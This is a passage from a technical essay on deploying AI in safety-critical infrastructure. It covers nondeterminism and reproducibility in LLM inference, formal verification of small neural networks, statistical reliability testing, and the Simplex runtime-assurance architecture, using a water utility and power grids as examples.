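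*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that LLMs rarely need atomic additions to generate text. Some GPU programs use these operations to add results in the order that cores finish. That order is unpredictable, and many engineers used to blame it for differences between repeated runs. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that one GPU program for models with compressed weights did use atomic additions and gave different results from run to run.

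The main cause of differing answers on a shared server is the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. It changes with the load, and the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. A utility that asks a hosted model the same question at 3 a.m. and at 9 a.m. may get two answers because more people are using the server at nine. Cankaya varied the content of neighbouring requests and never saw it affect the result.

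A server as a whole may be deterministic, in that the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. A customer who repeats a request can still get different answers, because the other requests in the set may have changed.

Results depend on the type and number of processors. The matrix-multiplication circuits in successive GPU generations round differently, and the software adds numbers in a different order for each generation. Spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two also changes how the partial sums are combined. Switching between chips of the same type does not seem to change the results, because Cankaya got identical results from different cards of one type in two companies' data centres.

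### How one token changes an answer

Most rounding differences do not change the output, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the others. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two answers to the same question that were identical up to a certain point. For the next word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software chose the more probable word each time. Since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, the model then continued from two different texts.

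In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such texts diverge. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, and then again under a realistic server load. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it they usually differed again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference is harmless, but a near-tie between "open" and "close" in advice about a valve would not be.

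Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If each token has an independent probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 10,000. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to predict how often answers would differ between GPUs, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate. It also found that the number of changed tokens falls only in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changes, and only exact agreement removes them all.

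### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Operations that treat each number separately need no change. Three operations that add up many numbers do:

1. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network. The software gives each request's sum to a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.
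2. Matrix multiplication does most of the work. The software uses one fixed way of cutting the matrices into blocks, instead of choosing the fastest way for each batch size.
3. Attention combines the current token with the earlier ones, whose intermediate results the server keeps in a cache. The software puts new entries into the cache before it starts adding, so that the layout is always the same. It then cuts the sum into pieces of fixed size. A sum over 1,000 entries becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

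With these changes, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test, a smaller model wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a version that had improved attention. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs on servers.

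The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in tokens produced per second. Gond and colleagues found that a single request that must be deterministic can slow all the others, because the whole batch then runs on the slower software. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic.

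### Different hardware

Batch-invariant software keeps the order of additions the same on one type of GPU, but another type may still give a different answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues studied how much hardware and batch size together affect a model's answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

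The largest spread came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. The gap between the best and worst settings was larger, since a standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

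With only 30 problems, though, 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in at least some of their wording between settings. A utility that moves a model to a new server may therefore see similar average performance but be unable to reproduce last month's advice exactly.

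The study's simplest remedy is FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits of precision. It reduced the share of problems with differing answers from over 90% to 2.2% in this example, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

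Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, has since nearly eliminated differences between a model's answers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Without any remedy, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different answers on at least two of the three, depending on the model and the test. ReproFuse makes the order of additions depend only on the size of the calculation. It also uses ordinary arithmetic units, whose results an international standard defines to the last bit, instead of the GPU's special matrix circuits. With ReproFuse, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test showed no differences. In the twelfth, one problem differed, which the team traced to the attention calculation, a step ReproFuse does not control. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It is not yet known whether it works across different manufacturers' chips.

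*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to keep a model's results the same when engineers spread it over more GPUs. The method adds partial sums in pairs, following a fixed tree so that the order of the additions never changes.

A less strict aim is to get the same decision and accept small numerical differences. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for data centres with mixed hardware. In its tests, full FP32 made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long, while the paper's method made each token take 1.7 to 2.2 times as long and kept final answers about as stable. That stability may be enough for an advisory component, where the operator cares whether the recommendation is the same. An investigator who finds a difference on replay would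 still have to work out whether rounding or something more serious caused it.

### Cheaper methods and current software

Several groups reduced the overhead of determinism in 2026 by controlling the batches instead of rewriting the arithmetic. This works because most GPU programs give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape.

Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed and then recalculate them in groups of fixed size. The server releases the tokens that match. If a token does not match, it goes back to the last one that did. In more than half of the requests, every token matched. Ordinary requests skip the check. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays the same. Their server produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant software.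 *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes both the width of the batch and the number of requests in it. This added 5% to 7% to the response time of vLLM, another widely used server program, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

These methods guarantee repeated answers only within one installation. A different GPU or software version can change the answer, as can a different batch size in Qi and colleagues' method. Other developers have kept the batch-invariant approach and made it faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant calculation with minimal loss of speed in a leading open model, and *Detent* (2026) aims for near-normal speed on servers with several GPUs by choosing the GPU program independently of the batch.

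An engineer can turn on batch invariance in vLLM with one setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta. It previously worked only on NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs, but now works on many NVIDIA GPUs, some AMD GPUs and Intel's equivalent chips. The developers list the models they have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and warn that some unusual model sizes do not yet work across several GPUs.

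*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete token scores bit by bit while varying the batch, cutting prompts into pieces and reusing cached results. It also compared the scores from generating a text with those from reading it back in. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons with each of two attention programs. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, the mode failed some comparisons of every kind with both programs. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed on Gemma, and on Llama with one of the two attention programs. A difference in scores does not always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard these failures as bugs. But a utility that relied on the setting's name without testing its own model could wrongly expect identical scores.

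In tests by its developers, the server program Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with a machine-checked proof that batching and caching cannot change the scores, subject to stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Vosti is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### A small network on its own controller

Most of these difficulties disappear if a small network with frozen weights runs on a dedicated controller beside the tank. The network does no sampling. The controller handles no requests from other users, so the batch size is always one. The processor and software stay the same until an engineer changes them. A single core can do all the additions in the order the program lists them.

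Engineers can also remove the rounding problem by using integers. Integers give the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space reserved for it. If each weight and each input is an integer between −127 and 127, one product is at most 16,129 and the sum of 32 products is at most 516,128, well within the range of a 32-bit register. The additions must also be done in integers. The program in which Cankaya found varying results stored its weights as integers but did the additions in floating point.

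The response time is easy to bound because the network does the same amount of work for every input. A network with 10 sensor readings as input, two layers of 32 units and the valve opening as its one output needs 10 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,376 multiplications. At a million multiplications and additions a second, which is slow for a modern chip, that takes about 1.4 milliseconds. Engineers have to allow for interruptions by other tasks and delays in fetching data from memory, but a limit of 10 milliseconds would leave a wide margin.

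An LLM has no fixed maximum response time, because it may need 50 tokens for one answer and 10,000 for the next. The operator can cap the number of tokens, but the model may then stop before it outputs a valve command. Requests may also wait in a queue when the server is busy.

Other conventional models differ in whether their computation time has a known limit. A random forest, one of the methods K-water uses, has a fixed number of trees of limited depth, so engineers can work out the maximum number of comparisons. A nearest-neighbour search takes longer as its archive of past situations grows, unless someone fixes its size.

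The measurements above all come from LLMs, so the case for exact repetition in small networks rests on how the arithmetic works. But a new compiler may reorder additions, and Cankaya notes that different versions of mathematical libraries return slightly different values for functions such as sines and exponentials. Exact repetition therefore needs checking when a technician replaces the controller. The utility can keep 1,000 recorded inputs with their outputs, run the inputs through the new controller, and compare every bit of the new outputs with the recorded ones before connecting the controller to the valve.

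### Agents and live data

An AI agent is harder to replay than a single answer because much of its input comes from outside the model. Suppose an agent at the water utility retrieves the tank level, a weather forecast and the pumping station's schedule, then recommends a setpoint. If an investigator runs it again the next day, all three inputs will have changed. The investigator has to give it the inputs recorded in the original run and make sure that the rerun cannot send a real command to a pump.

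Recorded replies help only while the agent makes the same requests. If a one-token change makes the agent request tomorrow's forecast instead of today's, the log has no reply for it. Qi and colleagues tested for this kind of change with 188 requests that required a model to call a software function. Changing only the batch altered the call in two of them. That is about 1%, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If the same rate applied independently to each of 50 calls, at least one call would change in about 41% of tasks.

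A prompt may contain live data that nobody notices. The standard template for one of Cooper and colleagues' models inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs because of the date alone, which looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant. The supplier of a hosted model may also have changed the model since the incident.

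### Retraining

Keeping the training data and program is no substitute for keeping the trained weights. Training usually begins with random weights and presents the data in random order. Engineers can repeat both by fixing the seeds, but rounding still causes differences. *DeepSeek-V4* identifies variation in the order of additions as the usual cause, often due to atomic additions, which are more common in training than in generating answers. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a small difference can grow over thousands of steps.

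The problem is older than LLMs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that image-recognition networks sometimes produced different results across software versions, across computing platforms, and between GPUs and ordinary processors, even with three separate seeds fixed.

Developers can avoid atomic additions in training, and DeepSeek did so to make debugging easier. Like repeatable training generally, this works only on a fixed platform and software release. A utility that retrains its dosing model five years later will probably be using a different platform and software release. The new model may be just as accurate on average and still recommend a different dose for a particular kind of water, so the tests of the old model do not cover it.

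### What to record

Cankaya lists five things an investigator needs to reproduce an LLM's calculation to the last bit, provided the software uses no floating-point atomic additions. They are the type of processor, the exact weights, the way the model is divided among processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. To replay a whole decision, the investigator also needs the input, the internal state and any sampling settings.

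| Record | LLM on a server | Small network in the tank's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complete prompt, including automatic fields such as the date, and every reply from a tool | The readings that reached the network, after any scaling |
| Internal state | The conversation so far and any stored notes | Any stored values, such as earlier readings |
| Model | Exact weights, in the number format in use | Exact weights, in the number format in use |
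| Software | Versions of the server program, libraries and GPU programs | Version of the controller's program |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs, and how the model is divided among them | Type of controller |
| Batch size | One number for each step, unless the software is batch-invariant | Always one |
| Randomness | Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | None |
| Output | The full answer and every tool call, with times | The command and the time it was sent |

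For the small network, the log needed for an exact replay takes very little storage. Ten readings of 4 bytes each, saved once a minute, come to about 21 megabytes a year, and the other entries change only when an engineer updates the component. For an LLM, the log must include the batch size at each step, a single number that servers do not normally save. If the server reads some prompts while it generates answers to others, the log must also include the lengths of the texts in the batch. A customer of a closed, hosted model has neither the weights nor the details of the hardware, so only the supplier could replay a run exactly.

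In plants that run for decades, the original GPU may no longer be available when an investigation begins. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and it matched the intermediate results of a small language model exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplications on three generations of GPU. Such programs are far slower than the hardware they imitate, but the delay is acceptable when an investigator needs to replay only one decision.

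### What exact repetition leaves open

A model can repeat a wrong answer exactly, like the trip set at 5.4 metres. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a server's inference can be deterministic even when its output differs from what the model should produce.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give a very different answer to a slightly different input. Suppose, for illustration, that one boundary between K-water's ten classes of water lies at a turbidity of 5 units, and that the calculation gives a dose of 20 milligrams per litre just below it and 30 just above. A reading of 4.99 will give a dose of 20 every time, on any identical controller. If the sensor drifts upward by 0.02 units, the reading becomes 5.01 and the dose rises to 30.

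## Evidence about inputs the model has never seen

A dosing network that jumps from 20 to 30 milligrams per litre between two nearly identical readings will pass any test of repeatability. Testing every input would expose the jump, but ten sensors allow 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million a second for 30 years would cover only about one in 10¹⁵ of them. Most inputs that a frozen network receives in service will therefore be untested, and safety depends on whether engineers can bound its outputs for those inputs. They can prove that a property holds for a range of inputs, or test a sample and estimate how often the component will fail.

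### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Suppose the tank's engineers want the network to open the inlet valve by at most 25% whenever the level is between 4 and 4.5 metres, whatever the demand forecast. A program called a verifier looks for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in that range for which the output breaks the condition.

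A network with one neuron is enough to show the method. Its inputs are the level L, in metres, and the forecast demand d, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). It calculates z = 90 − 20L + 10d and opens the valve by z per cent, or by 0 if z is negative.

1. L lies between 4 and 4.5, so −20L lies between −90 and −80.
2. d lies between 0 and 1, so 10d lies between 0 and 10.
3. Adding the lowest values and then the highest ones to 90 shows that z lies between 0 and 20.
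4. Replacing negative values by 0 changes nothing here, so the valve opens by at most 20%.

Four lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs, and the property holds for all of them with a margin of 5 points. In a larger network, the verifier does the same for each neuron in a layer and uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer.

The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the network. Suppose two neurons both pass on the level unchanged, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each value, 4 to 4.5, must allow for any difference from −0.5 to 0.5. Modern verifiers avoid much of this widening by bounding each neuron with straight-line formulas in the inputs, so that the two levels cancel out. If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and checks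 each separately. With unlimited time, the best methods always find a proof or a counterexample. In practice they may run out of time without establishing whether the property holds.

The same approach could find the jump in the dosing calculation. The property to check would be that raising the turbidity by 0.02 units never changes the dose by more than 1 milligram per litre, and the readings 4.99 and 5.01 would be a counterexample. This property compares two runs of the same network, a kind of comparison that the field's standard language for writing properties could not express until a new version came out in 2026.

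### What verifiers can handle

Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype used 45 small networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle these networks, when other methods could handle only networks a tenth of that size. Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each gives 186 problems. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

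These problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

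| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turn advice | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Control systems with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within a range | 6 proved and 6 refuted, of 12 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold within a tolerance, near a known load | 62 proved and 6 refuted, of 69 |
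| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 18 proved, of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each of its proofs covers only images very close to one photograph. The transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are hard to bound with straight lines. Existing methods can readily verify a dosing network with a few thousand parameters and ten inputs, even for properties that cover its whole operating range.

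Formal verification does not work for large language models, because they have billions of parameters and nobody can write "the advice is sound" as a condition on numbers. One set of problems in the competition concerns text, but a language model first turns each sentence into numbers. The verifier's proofs cover only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads those numbers, not the language model.

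Verifiers are software and can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner had one such answer and an unfinished newcomer had 955. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. This may be a real advance, but the problem set contains few cases with known counterexamples, so it would not expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. An engineer can reduce this risk by running two unrelated verifiers. In the long term, the organisers want each verifier to output a proof that other software can check.

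A proof can also miss rounding errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the controller rounds. An output proved to be at most 25% could therefore come out very slightly higher. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and the processor to decide borderline cases consistently. At the tank, the margin between the proven 20% and the 25% limit covers the rounding error.

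### Guarantees for a power grid

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied verification to neural networks that could help run a power grid. Grid operators look for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking limits on voltages, power lines and generators. The fastest network approximated these settings about 60,000 times as quickly as conventional software. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, and the simulated grids had between 57 and 793 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet.

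Testing and proof can give very different worst-case figures. On the largest grid, a conventionally trained network that predicts the voltage at every bus never violated a voltage limit by more than 1% of the nominal voltage in 5,000 test cases. The best bound that α,β-CROWN could guarantee was 53 times the nominal voltage, which is too loose to be useful. The team then trained a second network with a penalty on its guaranteed worst case. Its largest violation in testing was greater, at 5%, but the guaranteed bound fell to 35%. The true worst case lies between those two figures. Part of the gap comes from the verifier's approximations and its five-minute time limit.

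Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind. "Complete" means that they obtained a guaranteed bound for every type of limit, but many of the bounds still allow violations. A voltage 35% beyond its limit would be unacceptable on a real grid, and they acknowledge that the figure may have to fall before wide use. Other bounds rule out violations. On the 57-bus grid, for example, the verifier proved that the second network would never overload a line.

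Even that proof depends on a model of the grid. It holds only if every load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, the grid is in a steady state, and the lines are connected as the equations describe. It leaves out how quickly generators can change their output, which the team plans to add. Equations written for the intact grid would have stopped applying when the first of three lines disconnected in Ohio in 2003.

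### From the network to the process

To prove that the tank cannot overflow, engineers need a model of the tank as well as the proof that the valve opens by at most 20%. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) uses a similar water tower as a test problem for software that designs controllers. Its model calculates the volume of water from the flows in and out, with an upper limit to prevent overflow and a lower limit to keep a reserve for firefighting.

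Suppose a fully open inlet raises the level in the tank by 0.6 metres an hour, and the town's demand always lowers it by at least 0.15 metres an hour. At 20% open, the inlet adds at most 0.12 metres an hour. The level therefore falls whenever it is above 4 metres and never reaches the trip at 4.5. The argument also assumes that the level sensor is accurate, that the flow is proportional to the valve opening, and that the valve soon reaches the position the network outputs.

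Suppose a repair crew shuts the main below the tank, so that the town draws no water, while the forecast stays at its maximum. The water rises from 4 metres to the trip level in about six hours. This happens even though the proof about the network is still correct, because the assumption about the town's demand has failed.

Research on grid control makes similar assumptions. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) requires a neural network that helps control a small grid's frequency to keep that frequency within limits and the whole system stable. It assumes that the grid model is linear and that disturbances, such as sudden changes in load, stay within a known bound. One of the competition's control problems goes further and replaces the physics of a small drone with a second neural network trained to imitate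 it. How well a proof about the two networks applies to the real drone depends on how accurate that imitation is.

It is also harder to prove things about a controller and its process together than about a network alone. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) notes that exact methods can be hard to apply to deep networks or to systems with many changing quantities. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), engineers can calculate every path that a moderate-sized grid model might take after a disturbance. But the earlier studies it reviews did this for grids with passive controls or none, without a mechanism that corrects unsafe commands as they arise.

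### Counting failure-free hours

Engineers can test a component statistically without modeling the network's internals. They run the component under realistic conditions, count the failures, and calculate which failure rates the count rules out.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center model failures in conventional programs. In their model, a program makes K decisions an hour, each with the same small probability p of being wrong. The only randomness is in which inputs arrive. The probability of no failure in t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−rt), where r = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

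To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be long enough that a component with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of passing it:

1. Set e^(−rt) = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives rt = ln 20, or about 3.
3. The test therefore needs t = 3/r hours without a single failure.

For a rate of one failure in ten million hours, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The table shows how the time grows for one unit and for 43 units, the number of automated plants K-water has.

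| Failure rate to be ruled out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 43 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 80 years |

The last row is the threshold for SIL 3 in continuous operation. Aviation can require a stricter one. For a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculated that the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

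The calculation assumes no failures. One failure raises the required time from 3/r to about 4.7/r, and if engineers then repair or retrain the component, the count starts again. Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how fast a program improves as its errors are removed. In their most detailed example, engineers would have to remove 23 errors before the extrapolation predicted the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

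Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that the reliability that society asks of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. The standards have not fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

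Rarely used safety functions are easier to test because the tester counts demands instead of hours. By the same reasoning, showing that the probability of failure per demand is below p takes about 3/p demands without a failure. To show that a trip fails on fewer than one demand in 100, a utility needs about 300 successful demands, which it could stage in a few months.

### When conditions change

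Test results apply only if the inputs in service resemble those in the test. The dosing network that misjudges very cold, very cloudy water has a failure probability of 0.002 only while such water makes up 0.2% of readings. If building work upstream muddies the river and raises that share to 2%, the network fails ten times as often with the same weights, and a test finished the year before would not show the increase.

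Engineers call such a change drift. It can happen when sensors age, pipes corrode or customers change their habits, and an AI component can also cause it. For example, records from the years when a PID controller held the tank near 3 metres contain few readings at 1.5 metres. If a new model lets the level fall that far in the evenings to save electricity, it will be operating in conditions that the records hardly cover.

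Butler and Finelli noted that even more testing is needed if the failure rate varies over time, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each period. The river could change during 3,400 years of testing, and the failure rate could change with it.

Formal proofs are less sensitive to this kind of change. The proof that the valve opens by at most 20% holds for every level between 4 and 4.5 metres, whether the tank is in that range once a year or every night. Drift can undermine the proof only by taking an input outside the stated range, which software can check during operation, or by making the model of the process wrong, which is much harder to notice.

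### Shortening the wait

Simulation is the most promising way to gather enough hours for a slow process. If the tank's network makes one decision a minute, it makes 1.8 billion decisions in thirty million hours, and a computer that simulates 1,000 a second would finish them in three weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted this reasoning for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. They added that somebody must check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

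It is difficult to find 1.8 billion realistic inputs. Ten years of readings, taken once a minute, provide about 5 million. A simulator has to generate the rest, and if its designers never thought of ice on the level sensor, the network will pass three weeks of tests that never include it. Simulation is excellent for finding failures, but it is much weaker as evidence of a very low failure rate.

Operators can instead gather evidence under real conditions by running many units in parallel. With 10,000 identical units, 30 million hours take about four months. But the hours count towards a particular site only if its conditions resemble those at the other sites, so hours from 42 plants on clear rivers are weak evidence about a forty-third on a muddy one. All the units must run the same version throughout, and staff must recognise failures when they happen. If the component is already in control,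 the public also bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

Prior knowledge can shorten a test too. Engineers may know that a similar component has worked for years, that an experienced team built this one, or that a verifier has proved some of its properties. Without such knowledge, a test supports only weak conclusions. If an engineer treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance that a component survives another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s), so a component that has run for a year without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving a second year.

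But engineers can be wrong about their prior knowledge. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who makes a claim about reliability and states a degree of confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a trip fails on at most one demand in 100,000. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the trip always fails. The overall probability of failure could then be just over 1%, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt. To support a claim of one in 100,000 in this way, the expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure, and few people can justify such confidence about anything as complicated as a plant. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

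### Matching evidence to authority

Modest reliability is enough for many uses if something else protects the public. Suppose 43 plants run a valve-controlling network for a month and it never drives the water to the trip level. If the plants are similar, this is evidence that the network would do so less than once every 10,000 hours on average, or slightly less than once a year. With a separate trip that fails on one demand in 200, the tank would overflow at most about once in 230 years. Without the trip, it could overflow and flood the road almost every year.

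| Authority | Evidence that can support it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a person | Tests on recent records from the same plant | Whether the person notices the remaining errors |
| Choosing setpoints | The same tests, and a proof that setpoints stay in range and do not jump | Whether a permitted setpoint is a sensible one that day |
| Commanding equipment | Months of failure-free operation, and a proof covering the network and the process | Drift, and errors in the model of the process |
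| Performing a safety function | Hundreds or thousands of realistic demands, and a proof of the complete safety rule | Usually too much to rely on the network alone |

At present, evidence about how a language model will behave on inputs it has never seen can only be statistical, so the case for giving it more than an advisory role has to rest on the system around it.

Proof works best for the safety functions where AI is least useful. If an engineer can state a rule such as "close the inlet at 4.5 metres" precisely enough to verify a network against it, a float switch can do the same job. A network would be more useful for detecting a hazard that no simple sensor can, such as a person lying on a railway track. But nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, so no verifier can prove that the network will always detect one. The evidence has to come from testing, and 3,000 detections without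 a miss would support a claim of no better than one failure in 1,000, for people and weather like those in the test.

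## Simple controllers that limit and replace the AI

A neural network may control a valve even if engineers can't rule out rare errors, as long as simpler equipment stops bad commands before they do harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and their safety proof covers the simpler equipment instead of the neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to solve the problem of ordinary software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had brought the process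 down.

A Simplex system has three parts:

1. A high-performance controller runs the process in normal conditions. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A much simpler controller, the fallback, stands ready. Engineers have proved that it keeps the process safe, though it may run the process less efficiently.
3. A runtime monitor checks the process at regular intervals. It lets the high-performance controller's commands through while the fallback could still rescue the process, and switches to the fallback before a rescue becomes impossible.

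The two controllers don't have to produce the same commands, as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive. Allowing the commands to differ avoids a problem with three-channel voting, where improving one channel has no effect because the other two outvote it. If engineers upgrade two channels and the new version has a bug, the two faulty channels outvote the one still running the old version.

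*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, gives another argument against voting. In Sha's model, the probability that a program works correctly over a fixed period is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. Suppose a company has 10 units of effort for a controller of complexity 1.

- One version works with a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%.
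- If three teams share the effort and vote, each version works with a probability of only 74%. The majority is right about 83% of the time, even if the versions fail independently.
- If half the effort goes into a fallback with a tenth of the complexity, the fallback works with a probability of e^(−0.02), or about 98%.

The formula is crude, but it explains why Sha preferred one simple, reliable core to several complicated versions. Foo's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose flight-control software pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older one derived from the 747. The slides already list neural networks as possible high-performance controllers, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two systems that use the design for deep learning.

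### What the safety claim rests on

Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes a Simplex system as one that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The safety argument has four steps:

1. The process starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
2. At each check, the monitor leaves the AI component in control only if the process is certain to be in such a state at the next check too.
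3. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps the process safe from then on.
4. The process therefore stays safe, whatever commands the AI component gives.

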